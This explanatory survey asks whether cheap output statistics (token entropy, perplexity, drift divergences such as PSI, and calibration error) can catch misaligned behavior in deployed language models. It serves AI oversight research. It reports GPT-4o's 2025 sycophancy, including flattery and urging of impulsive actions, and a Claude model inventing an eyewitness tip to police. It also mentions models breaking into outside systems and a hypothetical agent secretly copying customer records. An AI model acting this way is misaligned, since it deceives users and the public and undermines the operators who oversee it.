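# Can cheap output statistics catch misaligned behavior in deployed models?

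## What are cheap output statistics, and what would they have to catch?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. Once a company deploys a model, either to customers or internally, it may answer millions of requests a day, far more than people can read. Monitoring means checking these responses for signs of trouble. Some monitoring uses a second AI system to read the responses. Another kind takes less computation and uses output statistics, which are numbers calculated from the responses, or from the probabilities the model assigned to tokens, without interpreting the text.

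Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that the natural question for a deployed system is whether its behavior has changed, whereas the question in pre-release testing is whether a given answer is good. Output statistics are well suited to detecting change. But a deployed system changes all the time for harmless reasons, and an operator worried about deception or sabotage needs to know which changes are bad.

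### From token probabilities to entropy and perplexity

At each step the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

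Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are at one step. If the possible next tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. If only three tokens are possible at a step, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the three terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, and the entropy is their sum, 0.80 nats. If the probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy drops to 0.11 nats because the next token is nearly certain. The maximum for three tokens is 1.10 nats, when all three are equally likely. Output entropy is the average of the entropy at each step over all the tokens of a response.

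Perplexity looks only at the tokens that actually appear. For a text of T tokens y₁ to y_T, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ ln p(yₜ) )

where p(yₜ) is the probability the model gave to the t-th token just before it appeared. Three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1 have a perplexity of 2.7, roughly as if the model had faced between two and three equally likely options each time. When the software samples from the model's unaltered distribution, the expected value of −ln p for the token it draws is exactly the entropy at that step, so over long responses the two measures tend to move together. They can come apart when a model scores text that it did not write.

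Neither formula contains a term for truth or intent. If the model puts 98 percent probability on each token of a sentence, the sentence has low entropy whether it is true or false. Xie similarly distinguishes confidence, which comes from quantities such as token probabilities and entropy, from validity, which is whether an uncertainty statement means what it is supposed to mean under the conditions of use.

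The last two statistics are drift divergence and calibration. A drift divergence measures how far the current distribution of some quantity, such as response length or entropy, is from its distribution during a reference period of normal operation. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80 percent confidence, about 80 percent of them are correct.

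### Cost and access

A model already computes token probabilities to generate text. Suppose a response has 500 tokens and the operator keeps the 20 largest probabilities at each step. Computing entropy from these 10,000 numbers takes a few tens of thousands of arithmetic operations. Having a fairly small model with 8 billion parameters read the same response takes about 16 billion operations per token, or about 8 trillion in total.

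Such a reader may be a guard model (a separate classifier that scores how unsafe a conversation is) or an AI judge (a general-purpose model instructed to grade responses). The cost of judging grows in proportion to traffic. *Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) observes that operators therefore tend to judge a small portion of their traffic and leave the rest unmonitored. The paper's own method needs no model run beyond the one that generates the response.

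A scan that takes little compute can also select which transcripts get a more compute-intensive review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one such search. After its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, the company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged, about 2 percent of the total. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe. It had a great advantage over general monitoring because the investigators knew what they were looking for and internet access leaves visible marks in a transcript.

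The statistics available depend on who is monitoring the model. The company that runs a model can log its full probability distribution at every step. Outside customers usually reach it through an API (a programming interface), and many APIs return probabilities for only the most likely tokens, at most 20 on the commercial services that Memoli Buffa and Del Corro considered. The usual workaround is to apply the entropy formula to those tokens alone. This omits the probability of all other tokens, but Memoli Buffa and Del Corro found little difference between the result and entropy computed over the full vocabulary. A customer whose API returns only text cannot compute entropy but can still measure drift in length or word frequencies. Calibration takes the most work of these statistics, since somebody must establish which answers were right.

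### One response or thousands

A monitor can score each response and flag the unusual ones, or it can average a statistic over thousands of responses and track changes in that average. The two methods catch different things.

Suppose output entropy varies from response to response with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats. The average of 10,000 independent responses then has a standard error of 0.3/√10,000, or 0.003. If some change raises the entropy of every response by 0.02 nats, nobody could tell from a single response, but the average rises by almost seven standard errors. If instead just one of the 10,000 responses is bad, and its entropy is 1 nat above normal, the average rises by only 0.0001, which is too small to detect. Scored on its own, that response is more than three standard deviations above the mean, but if the harmless responses follow a bell curve, about four of them will be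 that high by chance. Neither method can detect a bad response with ordinary entropy.

Xie points out that successive responses in real traffic are not independent, because users adapt to earlier responses, and tools and retrieved documents feed back into later prompts. When successive responses resemble one another, the formula underestimates the noise in the average.

Averaging also helps in practice, at least for measuring correctness. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro trained a small classifier on entropy summaries from two sets of test questions, then used it to estimate a model's accuracy on eight other sets. For Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, the estimates were off by 3 percentage points on average. The estimate for a whole set could be accurate even when the classifier was barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, because its errors on individual answers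 cancelled out. Results for the other eight models were mostly weaker.

### Misaligned behavior, honest error and benign shift

Alignment is a different target from correctness. Misaligned behavior is conduct that departs from what developers and users intend, such as deception, sabotage or extreme sycophancy (telling people what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them). An ordinary error is a failure at a task the model was carrying out as intended, but it can produce the same output as misaligned behavior. For example, an assistant may put a wrong total on an invoice because it added incorrectly or because its training rewarded making the accounts look healthy. A statistic computed from the invoice alone has the same value in both cases.

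Benign shift is a change in traffic, language, task mix or model version that alters the statistics but does no harm. It is common, for example when homework questions return after school holidays or a company opens its service in a new country. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro warn that new prompt instructions or a different answer format can change entropy without changing what the model can do. The temperature setting can also change entropy. The software divides the model's token scores by the temperature before applying softmax, so a lower temperature concentrates probability on the leading tokens. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 turns the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 into 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and the entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.35 nats. If the operator's logs record probabilities after this step, the logged entropy will drop sharply when an engineer lowers the temperature.

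Recall is the share of misaligned cases that a monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. If 10 of 1,000 responses are misaligned, and a monitor flags 8 of those and 99 of the other 990, its recall is 80 percent and its false positive rate is 10 percent. Lowering the threshold for flagging a response raises both rates.

AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores above a randomly chosen good one. Suppose two bad responses score 0.9 and 0.4, and three good ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The bad response scores higher in five of the six possible bad-good pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. When Memoli Buffa and Del Corro used average entropy to tell Phi-3.5-Mini's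 wrong answers from its right ones on a set of competition mathematics problems, the AUROC was 0.73. Those wrong answers were honest errors, so the result doesn't show how well entropy would detect deception.

### A diffuse failure: GPT-4o in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered its users. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes overly supportive but disingenuous responses in a product with 500 million weekly users. Its longer follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. No single response had to be shocking, because the harm came from a shift in the model's behavior across a great many conversations.

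The update's offline evaluations, which run a new model on prepared questions, generally looked good, including those that tested behavior. The A/B test results generally looked good too. In that test, a small number of users tried the new version while OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and usage patterns. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favorable numbers and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

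The ratings and usage figures in the A/B test are themselves aggregate statistics that are easy to collect. They moved in the reassuring direction, as users who tried the flattering model seemed to like it. The update had also added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which OpenAI believes helped to weaken the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Because training and testing relied on the same kind of evidence, the test was poorly suited to revealing what the training had done.

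The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage, internal signals and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation, and on Monday it began a full rollback. Neither account includes entropy or drift figures for the update, so we can't tell from this case whether those statistics would have changed.

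### A rare failure: the false police tip of July 2026

The other case is a single form submission. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers several kinds of misconduct by Claude models, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites. In the best-known instance, Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a tip.

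Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model as writing "I recall seeing someone matching the description" in the area. The page contained no description of a perpetrator. The model's instructions forbade it to log in, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out forms in general. The episode counts here as misaligned behavior because Anthropic plainly did not intend the model to invent an eyewitness account for a murder inquiry, though it could also be read as a clumsy attempt at an odd assignment, and the company rates the impact as minimal.

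The tip was in plain, polite English. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police site marked it as spam, and the department didn't know about it until Anthropic got in touch on October 7. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs only on September 28, 72 days after the event. This happened in an internal test, but customer traffic poses the same monitoring problem, since one bad transcript in a very large pile has no visible effect on any average.

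### The test for a monitor

For GPT-4o, an alarm would have had to come before that Sunday to improve on what people noticed unaided. A drift alarm that went off at every update would have given the staff no reason to stop, because OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, and this one was meant to change the model's manner. For the police tip, a monitor would have had to rank one ordinary-looking transcript near the top of the transcripts to be reviewed within days. In both cases, the statistic must respond more strongly to misaligned behavior than to benign shift, and soon enough for somebody to act.

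## What does output entropy track?

Output entropy has its best record as a predictor of whether an answer is right. A model that has learned how to solve a problem usually concentrates probability on a few next tokens, while one that hasn't spreads it more evenly over several continuations. If this holds across a deployed system's traffic, entropy should rise as accuracy falls. Most tests of this idea use questions with known answers, and a few use open conversation.

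### From entropy traces to estimated accuracy

Entropy Sentinel, the method that Memoli Buffa and Del Corro developed, estimates accuracy for a slice of traffic, meaning a group of similar requests such as coding questions. It first computes the entropy at each token from the 20 most likely candidates. The result is an entropy trace, a sequence of numbers as long as the response. Since responses differ in length, the method reduces each trace to a fixed set of statistics, including its mean, maximum, spread and percentiles. A small classifier converts these into a probability that the response is correct, and the last step averages the probabilities over the slice:

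estimated accuracy = (1/n) Σ P(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of responses and P(xᵢ) is the classifier's probability for the i-th one. If three responses get 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the estimated accuracy is 60 percent.

The classifier must be trained on responses that have been checked for correctness. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro ran nine open models, with 3 to 20 billion parameters, on ten sets of mathematics and science questions. They used another model to compare each final answer with the reference answer. For each of the nine models, they trained classifiers on one to four of the question sets and tested them on the rest.

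Single statistics separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well, with most AUROCs between 0.6 and 0.9. The best statistic varied by model and question set. For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of competition math problems, mean entropy had an AUROC of only 0.56, while the sum of entropy over all tokens had 0.89. The sum also grows with response length, which helps because wrong answers tend to be longer.

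The estimates for whole slices were better than these figures might suggest. When the training data combined grade-school arithmetic with olympiad problems, the average error on the eight unseen sets was between 3 and 15 percentage points, depending on the model. Training on two sets of medium difficulty gave errors of 9 to 19 points. Four hard sets together did worse than the best pair, with a median error of 19 points compared with 9, probably because they contained too few successes for the classifier to learn from.

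A much simpler rule counts a response as correct if the highest entropy at any token stays below a threshold. Its median error over all the training choices was 8 points, compared with 13 for the standard classifier. An elaborate classifier therefore adds little to the information already in the trace.

Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, tested newer and larger reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Across Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1 on four sets of questions, mean entropy predicted correctness with an average AUROC of 0.67. Counting the tokens in the response did slightly better, at 0.69. But among responses of similar length, the AUROC for token count fell to 0.52, close to chance, while the AUROC for entropy was 0.66. Entropy therefore carries some information about correctness beyond response length, but not much for a single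 answer.

### Accurate averages from weak scores

Suppose a model gets 60 percent of a set of chemistry questions right, and the classifier gives every answer a 0.6 probability of being correct. Its estimate of the model's accuracy on the set is exactly right, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives right and wrong answers the same score. If it gives 0.3 to every answer on a harder set where 30 percent are right, its accuracy estimate is again exact. The scores show which set is harder, but not which answers within either set are wrong.

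Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's results resemble this example. Differences in AUROC accounted for less than 10 percent of the variation in the slice errors across combinations of model and question set. An accurate average requires a well-calibrated classifier.

Averaging cancels errors that fall in both directions, but not a bias shared by the whole slice. With 1,000 independent responses and a calibrated classifier, chance alone would rarely put the estimate more than about 3 percentage points from the true share of right answers. An error of 10 points on a slice that size must be mostly bias, and collecting more traffic would not reduce that bias. An operator could still use such estimates to rank slices and send the worst to an AI judge. For eight of the nine models, the correlation between estimated and actual accuracy was at least 0.90 with the better training pair.

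This makes entropy a reasonable tool for aggregate monitoring of quality, where a failure affects a sizable share of responses.

### Judge scores on open conversation

Chat responses have no answer key, so Memoli Buffa and Del Corro used GPT-5.4-Mini's scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, for responses to real user prompts. The prompts fell into 11 categories. For each category, the researchers trained on the other ten and predicted its average score. The table compares these results with the errors on mathematics and science from the better training pair.

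| Model | Average error on unseen question sets, in percentage points | Correlation with judge scores across chat categories |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 3 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9 | 0.79 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 15 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13 | 0.54 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 8 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 4B | 8 | 0.22 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 7 | −0.22 |

Only the first four correlations are clearly different from zero. Good results on science questions did not guarantee good results on chat. Ministral 3 3B had one of the smallest errors in the first column but the only negative correlation in the second. The researchers could not explain why the models differ, so an operator would have to check the method on its own model and traffic. Response length doesn't explain the four clear correlations, since length alone was a weaker predictor in each case and adding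 it to the entropy statistics changed almost nothing.

The relationship between entropy and quality also changed direction between tasks. In the four models that tracked the judge, chat categories with higher mean entropy received higher scores, with correlations from 0.78 to 0.94. On the science questions, high entropy usually went with wrong answers. An alarm that treated high entropy as a sign of poor quality would therefore have ranked the chat categories backwards. One possible explanation is that a story allows many good next words while a bug fix allows few, and the judge marks stories more generously than bug fixes.

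### The shape of an entropy trace

Mean entropy discards the order of the values, and a few tokens may dominate it. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports that about 60 percent of the tokens in reasoning traces contribute almost nothing to the total entropy. Most of it comes from a small number of tokens, mainly at transitions in the reasoning. Two responses can therefore have the same mean even if entropy rose briefly at the start of one and repeatedly throughout the other. *ERR+* (2026) examined reasoning models on competition mathematics and found that the running mean of entropy fell during correct solutions and stayed high in incorrect ones.

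Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EDIS*, turned this kind of pattern into a score, the Entropy Dynamics Instability Score. It counts two events. A burst occurs when entropy is higher by more than a set amount than it was a fixed number of tokens earlier. A rebound occurs when entropy exceeds its lowest earlier value by more than a set amount. The score is

EDIS = ½ (bursts + rebounds) × (1 + variance of the trace)

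Two traces can have the same mean entropy but different scores. For example, a six-token trace with entropy 0.3 throughout has the same mean as one with entropies 0, 0.1, 0.8, 0, 0.1 and 0.8. In this example, a burst is a rise of more than 0.5 over two tokens, and a rebound is a rise of more than 0.5 above the earlier minimum. The flat trace scores zero. The uneven trace has two bursts, two rebounds and a variance of 0.13, so it scores about 2.3.

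Zhu and colleagues compared EDIS with mean entropy on 26,356 answers that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small specialized model, gave to mathematics problems. EDIS separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.80, against 0.67 for mean entropy. Of the tenth of answers with the lowest EDIS, 91 percent were correct, compared with 61 percent of the tenth with the lowest mean entropy.

How much of this comes from the shape of the entropy sequence is less certain. EDIS does not divide its counts by the number of tokens, so repeating the uneven six-token pattern doubles the score while mean entropy stays at 0.3. Longer answers therefore tend to score higher, and they are also more often wrong. Most tokens have almost no entropy, so the earlier minimum soon gets close to zero. After that, the rebound count is roughly the number of tokens above a threshold, regardless of their order. The thresholds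 also need recalibrating for each new model.

Zhao (2026), in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, offers cleaner evidence that order matters. Zhao interrupted a model's solution after each step, sampled five completions, and computed the entropy of their final answers. On 300 grade-school problems, solutions whose entropy never rose more than slightly were correct 69 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for the rest, and the advantage persisted after Zhao controlled for solution length. The total fall in entropy did not predict correctness, partly because some solutions settled quickly on a wrong answer. But this entropy measures disagreement among sampled answers, which took about 1,500 tokens per question to produce, so it can't be computed from an ordinary response alone.

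The pattern is weaker in agents, which use tools such as web browsers and command lines over many steps. In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found that entropy often fell after a tool returned its result, whether the final answer was right or wrong. Some long, incorrect runs had low mean entropy. After reading a tool's output, a model can become confident about what to write next while pursuing the wrong solution.

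### Ordinary causes of entropy change

Temperature shifts entropy directly and can also change how informative entropy is. When Memoli Buffa and Del Corro raised the temperature for Phi-3.5-Mini from 0.3 to 1.0, the AUROC of mean entropy on competition mathematics rose from 0.66–0.70 to 0.72–0.75. They recommend retraining the classifier whenever the serving configuration changes.

Longer outputs tend to have lower average token uncertainty but a higher total. In tests of Llama 3.1 8B on translation, mathematics and summarization, *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) found that perplexity and mean token entropy fell as outputs got longer. To isolate the effect of length, Braun and colleagues inserted counting sequences ("1, 2, 3" and so on) of up to 20,000 tokens into Gemma 4's reasoning on 24 easy factual questions and kept the answer fixed. Mean entropy fell toward the very low entropy of the counting,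 while summed token uncertainty grew. Ordinary work would dilute the average in the same way. If the first 100 tokens of a response average 0.5 nats of entropy and the model then copies out 900 tokens of a file at 0.01 nats each, the average for the whole response is 0.06 nats.

Answer length can also distort the tests that make entropy look useful. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that a bias shared by an uncertainty score and a correctness measure skews AUROC rankings. They found a shared length bias across seven grading methods, with AI judges the least affected.

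The language of a question can have a large effect on entropy even when the meaning stays the same. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, translated factual questions into four languages and measured entropy at the first token of the answer. On questions about which country a place is in, the average over three models was 0.31 in English, 0.67 in German and 1.66 in Bengali. If 5 percent of these questions switched from English to Bengali, the average first-token entropy would rise by about a fifth with no change to the model. The models also made more mistakes in Bengali, so the higher entropy partly reflects less accurate answers.

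Averages over longer texts may depend less on language. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) measured the negative log-probability that models assigned to the same content in 23 languages. The total varied by a factor of 2.6, but the average per token was nearly constant, because the languages with higher totals also took more tokens. Perplexity, which depends on the average per token, would therefore barely differ between the languages.

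Average output entropy can change with the mix of tasks, even if the model responds to each prompt as before. For example, if a service handles only creative writing, averaging 1.0 nat, and coding, averaging 0.3, then increasing the share of creative writing from 20 to 40 percent raises average entropy from 0.44 to 0.58 nats. Reinforcement learning can also change the average, even when traffic stays the same.

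An operator can remove some of these effects by tracking entropy separately for each language, task and range of lengths. But each split leaves fewer responses in each group, which makes the group's average noisier. Splitting by length can also hide misaligned behavior that makes responses longer, such as an agent taking extra steps that nobody requested.

### Quality and intent

Even the link between entropy and correctness needs explaining. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) points out that entropy depends only on a model's own probabilities, while correctness depends on an outside set of valid answers. Training can link the two by making correct reasoning more probable.

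Output entropy is less directly related to intent than to correctness. Entropy Sentinel trained its classifiers on correctness labels or a judge's scores, neither of which recorded whether a model was trying to do what its developers and users wanted. A coding agent might write flawless code that secretly copies customer records to an outside server. Another might make an honest attempt at a difficult task, fail, and produce a trace full of uncertainty. A probe that tracked competence perfectly would rate the first agent above the second.

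Judge scores reflect more than competence, but they also reflect the judge's preferences. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro acknowledge that a probe trained on a biased judge inherits the bias. If a judge had favored the flattery in the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, a probe trained on that judge's scores would probably have shown an improvement.

One could instead train the classifier on examples of misaligned behavior. That would require a reliable collection of examples, and it would work only if misaligned responses differed in entropy from harmless ones on the same tasks. Whether deceptive answers differ in this way would have to be tested separately.

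### "Ethical entropy"

One measure with a similar name, "ethical entropy," is meant to capture alignment. Fadli (2025), in *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models*, defines it over five categories of behavior instead of tokens: helpful and aligned, helpful but misaligned, appropriate refusal, inappropriate refusal, and off-topic. For each prompt, Fadli sampled 100 responses and used a classifier to assign each one to a category. Ethical entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of responses in category i.

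This is the usual entropy formula, but the classifier has to categorize every response by its meaning. Fadli built the classifier by fine-tuning T5, a language model, on 1,500 responses that people had labeled. One evaluation uses 100 responses to each of 100 prompts, or 10,000 generations. Ethical entropy is therefore different from token entropy, and measuring it takes substantial labeling and compute.

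Fadli reports an average ethical entropy of 0.70 nats for less-aligned models and 0.12 for versions with more alignment training. The second group behaved more consistently across repeated responses, but this alone doesn't show that it behaved better, because the formula treats all categories of behavior alike. A model that gives a misaligned answer every time has an ethical entropy of zero. A model that helps properly in 90 of 100 responses and refuses appropriately in the other 10 scores 0.33 nats, above the ceiling of 0.2 that Fadli suggests regulators could adopt.

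The proposed alarm is also extremely sensitive. It samples 50 responses to each new prompt and goes off when ethical entropy changes by more than 0.001 nats. If all 50 responses to one prompt fall into the same category, and just one response to the next prompt falls into a different category, entropy rises by about 0.1 nats, a hundred times the limit. An operator already running the classifier would learn more from the share of responses it labels misaligned.

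## What do drift divergences and calibration measure?

A drift divergence compares whole distributions, so it can detect changes that leave the average the same. If every response used to be about 300 words long, and now half are 100 words and half are 500, the mean length is still 300. Banks face the same problem in credit scoring, where a model estimates how likely a borrower is to default. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) point out that two applicant traits can shift at once, one raising the estimated risk and the other lowering it, so the average hardly moves.

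### Four measures of distance

Suppose an operator sorts responses into three groups by length. In the reference period 50 percent were short, 30 percent medium and 20 percent long. This week the shares are 40, 30 and 30 percent. Call this week's distribution P, with shares pᵢ, and the reference distribution Q, with shares qᵢ. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The three terms are −0.089, 0 and 0.122, which add up to 0.032. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It isn't symmetric, and swapping P and Q here gives 0.030.

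The population stability index (PSI), which banks use widely, adds the two KL divergences together:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

In the example it is 0.063. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is also symmetric, but it compares each distribution with M, the average of the two:

JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

This gives 0.008. The JS divergence can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69, while the KL divergence and the PSI have no upper limit.

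The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest gap between two sets of cumulative shares. In the reference period, 50 percent of responses were short and 80 percent were short or medium. This week those figures are 40 and 70 percent, so the KS distance is 0.10. The measure requires quantities with a natural order, such as length, and can be computed from the raw numbers without grouping them.

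These measures react differently to rare events. Suppose the share of responses longer than 10,000 words rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100. That category alone adds 0.046 to the PSI but only 0.003 to the JS divergence. Machine Learning Reference's *Population stability index* attributes the difference to the JS divergence's use of an average that includes the new observations. If the category was empty in the reference period, the KL divergence and the PSI become infinite, so operators usually merge such bins or add a small constant to each.

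### Lengths, tokens, refusals and embeddings

An operator can apply all four measures to response length or output entropy. For token frequencies, each vocabulary entry is a category, and the KS distance is unsuitable because the order of the entries is arbitrary. A refusal rate has two categories, refused and answered. A program can estimate it by searching for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that," though it will miss refusals in unusual wording.

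An embedding represents a text as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, chosen so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Embeddings are harder to compare because they have too many dimensions to divide into bins. One common approach is to measure how far each new text lies from its nearest neighbors in a reference set. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this with numbers that the language model has already computed internally, which avoids running a second model. Its embedding covers only the input text, so the method can detect a change in users' requests but not a change in how the model answers the same requests.

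Whether a monitor detects a change can depend on which quantity it tracks. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a case in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation windows while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5.

### Divergence when nothing has changed

Two samples from an unchanged system almost never match exactly, so a measured divergence is nearly always above zero. For the PSI, the expected size of this noise follows from a short calculation. When p and q are close, each term of the sum is nearly (p − q)²/q. If a bin's true share is q, and the two samples contain N and M independent responses, the squared difference between the observed shares averages q(1 − q)(1/N + 1/M). Dividing by q leaves (1 − q)(1/N + 1/M). The shares of all B bins add up to 1, so the total over the bins is

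average PSI with no change ≈ (B − 1)(1/N + 1/M)

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation*, use the PSI to check that eBay assigns users evenly to its experiments. They give its full distribution as (1/N + 1/M) times a chi-square variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom. The mean of a chi-square variable equals its degrees of freedom, so the mean PSI is (B − 1)(1/N + 1/M), which agrees with the earlier result.

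With ten bins and 100 responses in each sample, the average PSI when the system hasn't changed is 9 × 0.02, or 0.18. With 10,000 responses in each, it is 0.0018. Many users treat a PSI of 0.10 as a warning and 0.25 as a reason to act. By the chi-square formula, about five in six comparisons between samples of 100 would exceed 0.10 with no change in the system, and nearly one in five would exceed 0.25.

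Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace both thresholds to a 1994 work by Lewis on credit scoring, which did not adjust them for sample size. They simulated a million samples for each of several cases, treating the reference shares as exactly known. With ten bins, 50 observations and no shift, the PSI reached 0.25 in 24 percent of samples. With a moderate real shift, for which the true PSI was 0.1, sampling noise raised the PSI to 0.25 or more in 55 percent of samples of 50 but only 0.03 percent of samples of 500.

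When traffic is heavy, fixed warning thresholds can miss real changes. Suppose a model's refusal rate rises from 10 to 13 percent, and the operator compares 10,000 responses from each period. The PSI is 0.009, which is more than 40 times the average it would have if the refusal rate hadn't changed, but less than a tenth of the warning threshold. An operator who relied on that threshold would ignore 300 extra refusals in every 10,000 responses. Potgieter and colleagues propose choosing the largest tolerable change in any category's share, then calculating the threshold from that tolerance, the sample size and the number of bins.

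Comparing token frequencies requires especially large samples. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a million tokens from each period, the formula gives an average of 0.1 even when nothing has changed. The formula is only a rough guide here because many tokens rarely appear and tokens within a response are not independent.

### Size without direction

Suppose the refusal rate doubles from 10 to 20 percent. The model may have started refusing to help with fraud, or refusing to answer ordinary medical questions. The PSI is 0.081 in both cases, and the other three measures are also the same, because the formulas use only the shares. Refusals rose in both cases, so recording the direction of the change wouldn't distinguish them either, and somebody has to read the requests the model refused.

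The cause may also lie outside the model. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a credit model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender enters the market and checks every potential customer's record for marketing, each customer gains an enquiry and appears riskier, though nobody's finances have changed. They warn that stability measures cannot distinguish such a change from a real shift in the population.

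### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), an early study of a deployed language model, shows how hard a real drift can be to interpret. Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same questions to the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Because the questions were fixed, a change in traffic could not explain the differences, and random sampling could explain only a little. In an opinion survey of GPT-3.5, an older model, 27 percent of answers changed between its March and June versions, compared with 3 to 7 percent between two runs of the same version.

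| Test of GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Average length of those answers, in characters | 638 | 4 |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21% | 5% |
| Opinion questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Code that ran and passed its tests as written | 52% | 10% |
| Code that passed after removal of surrounding text | 52% | 70% |

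Any divergence computed on response length would have detected the change in the prime-number answers. For the sensitive questions, the PSI is 0.26, while noise alone would give about 0.02 with two categories and 100 independent responses per version. Chen and colleagues interpret the drop in answers to these questions as a sign of a stronger safety layer, though the model also explained its refusals less. The drop in answers to opinion questions could count as welcome neutrality or as unhelpfulness.

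Whether the June version got worse at writing code depends on how its programs were tested. It tended to wrap them in formatting marks, which stopped them from running when pasted directly into a test system. With this extra text removed, more of the programs worked than in March. The first version of the study did not test the programs with the extra text removed, and *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the study counted an attempt to be helpful as a failure. The marks would still cause failures for a company whose software ran the code automatically.

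The essay also objected to the mathematics test, which at first contained only prime numbers. When tested on 500 composite numbers for the essay, the March version still nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite." The essay concluded that the model's behavior had changed but that the study contained no evidence of lost ability. Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites of their own, and the figures in the table come from that larger test. The March version did well on it, perhaps because these composites were easier. They were drawn at random, so more than half would have been even, while the essay's set excluded numbers with small factors. Both sides agreed that GPT-4 had changed but disagreed about what the change meant.

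### Expected calibration error

Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, at least has a standard of right and wrong built into it. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

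Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. The following invented example has 1,000 answers.

| Confidence group | Answers | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 70–90% | 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 90–100% | 500 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

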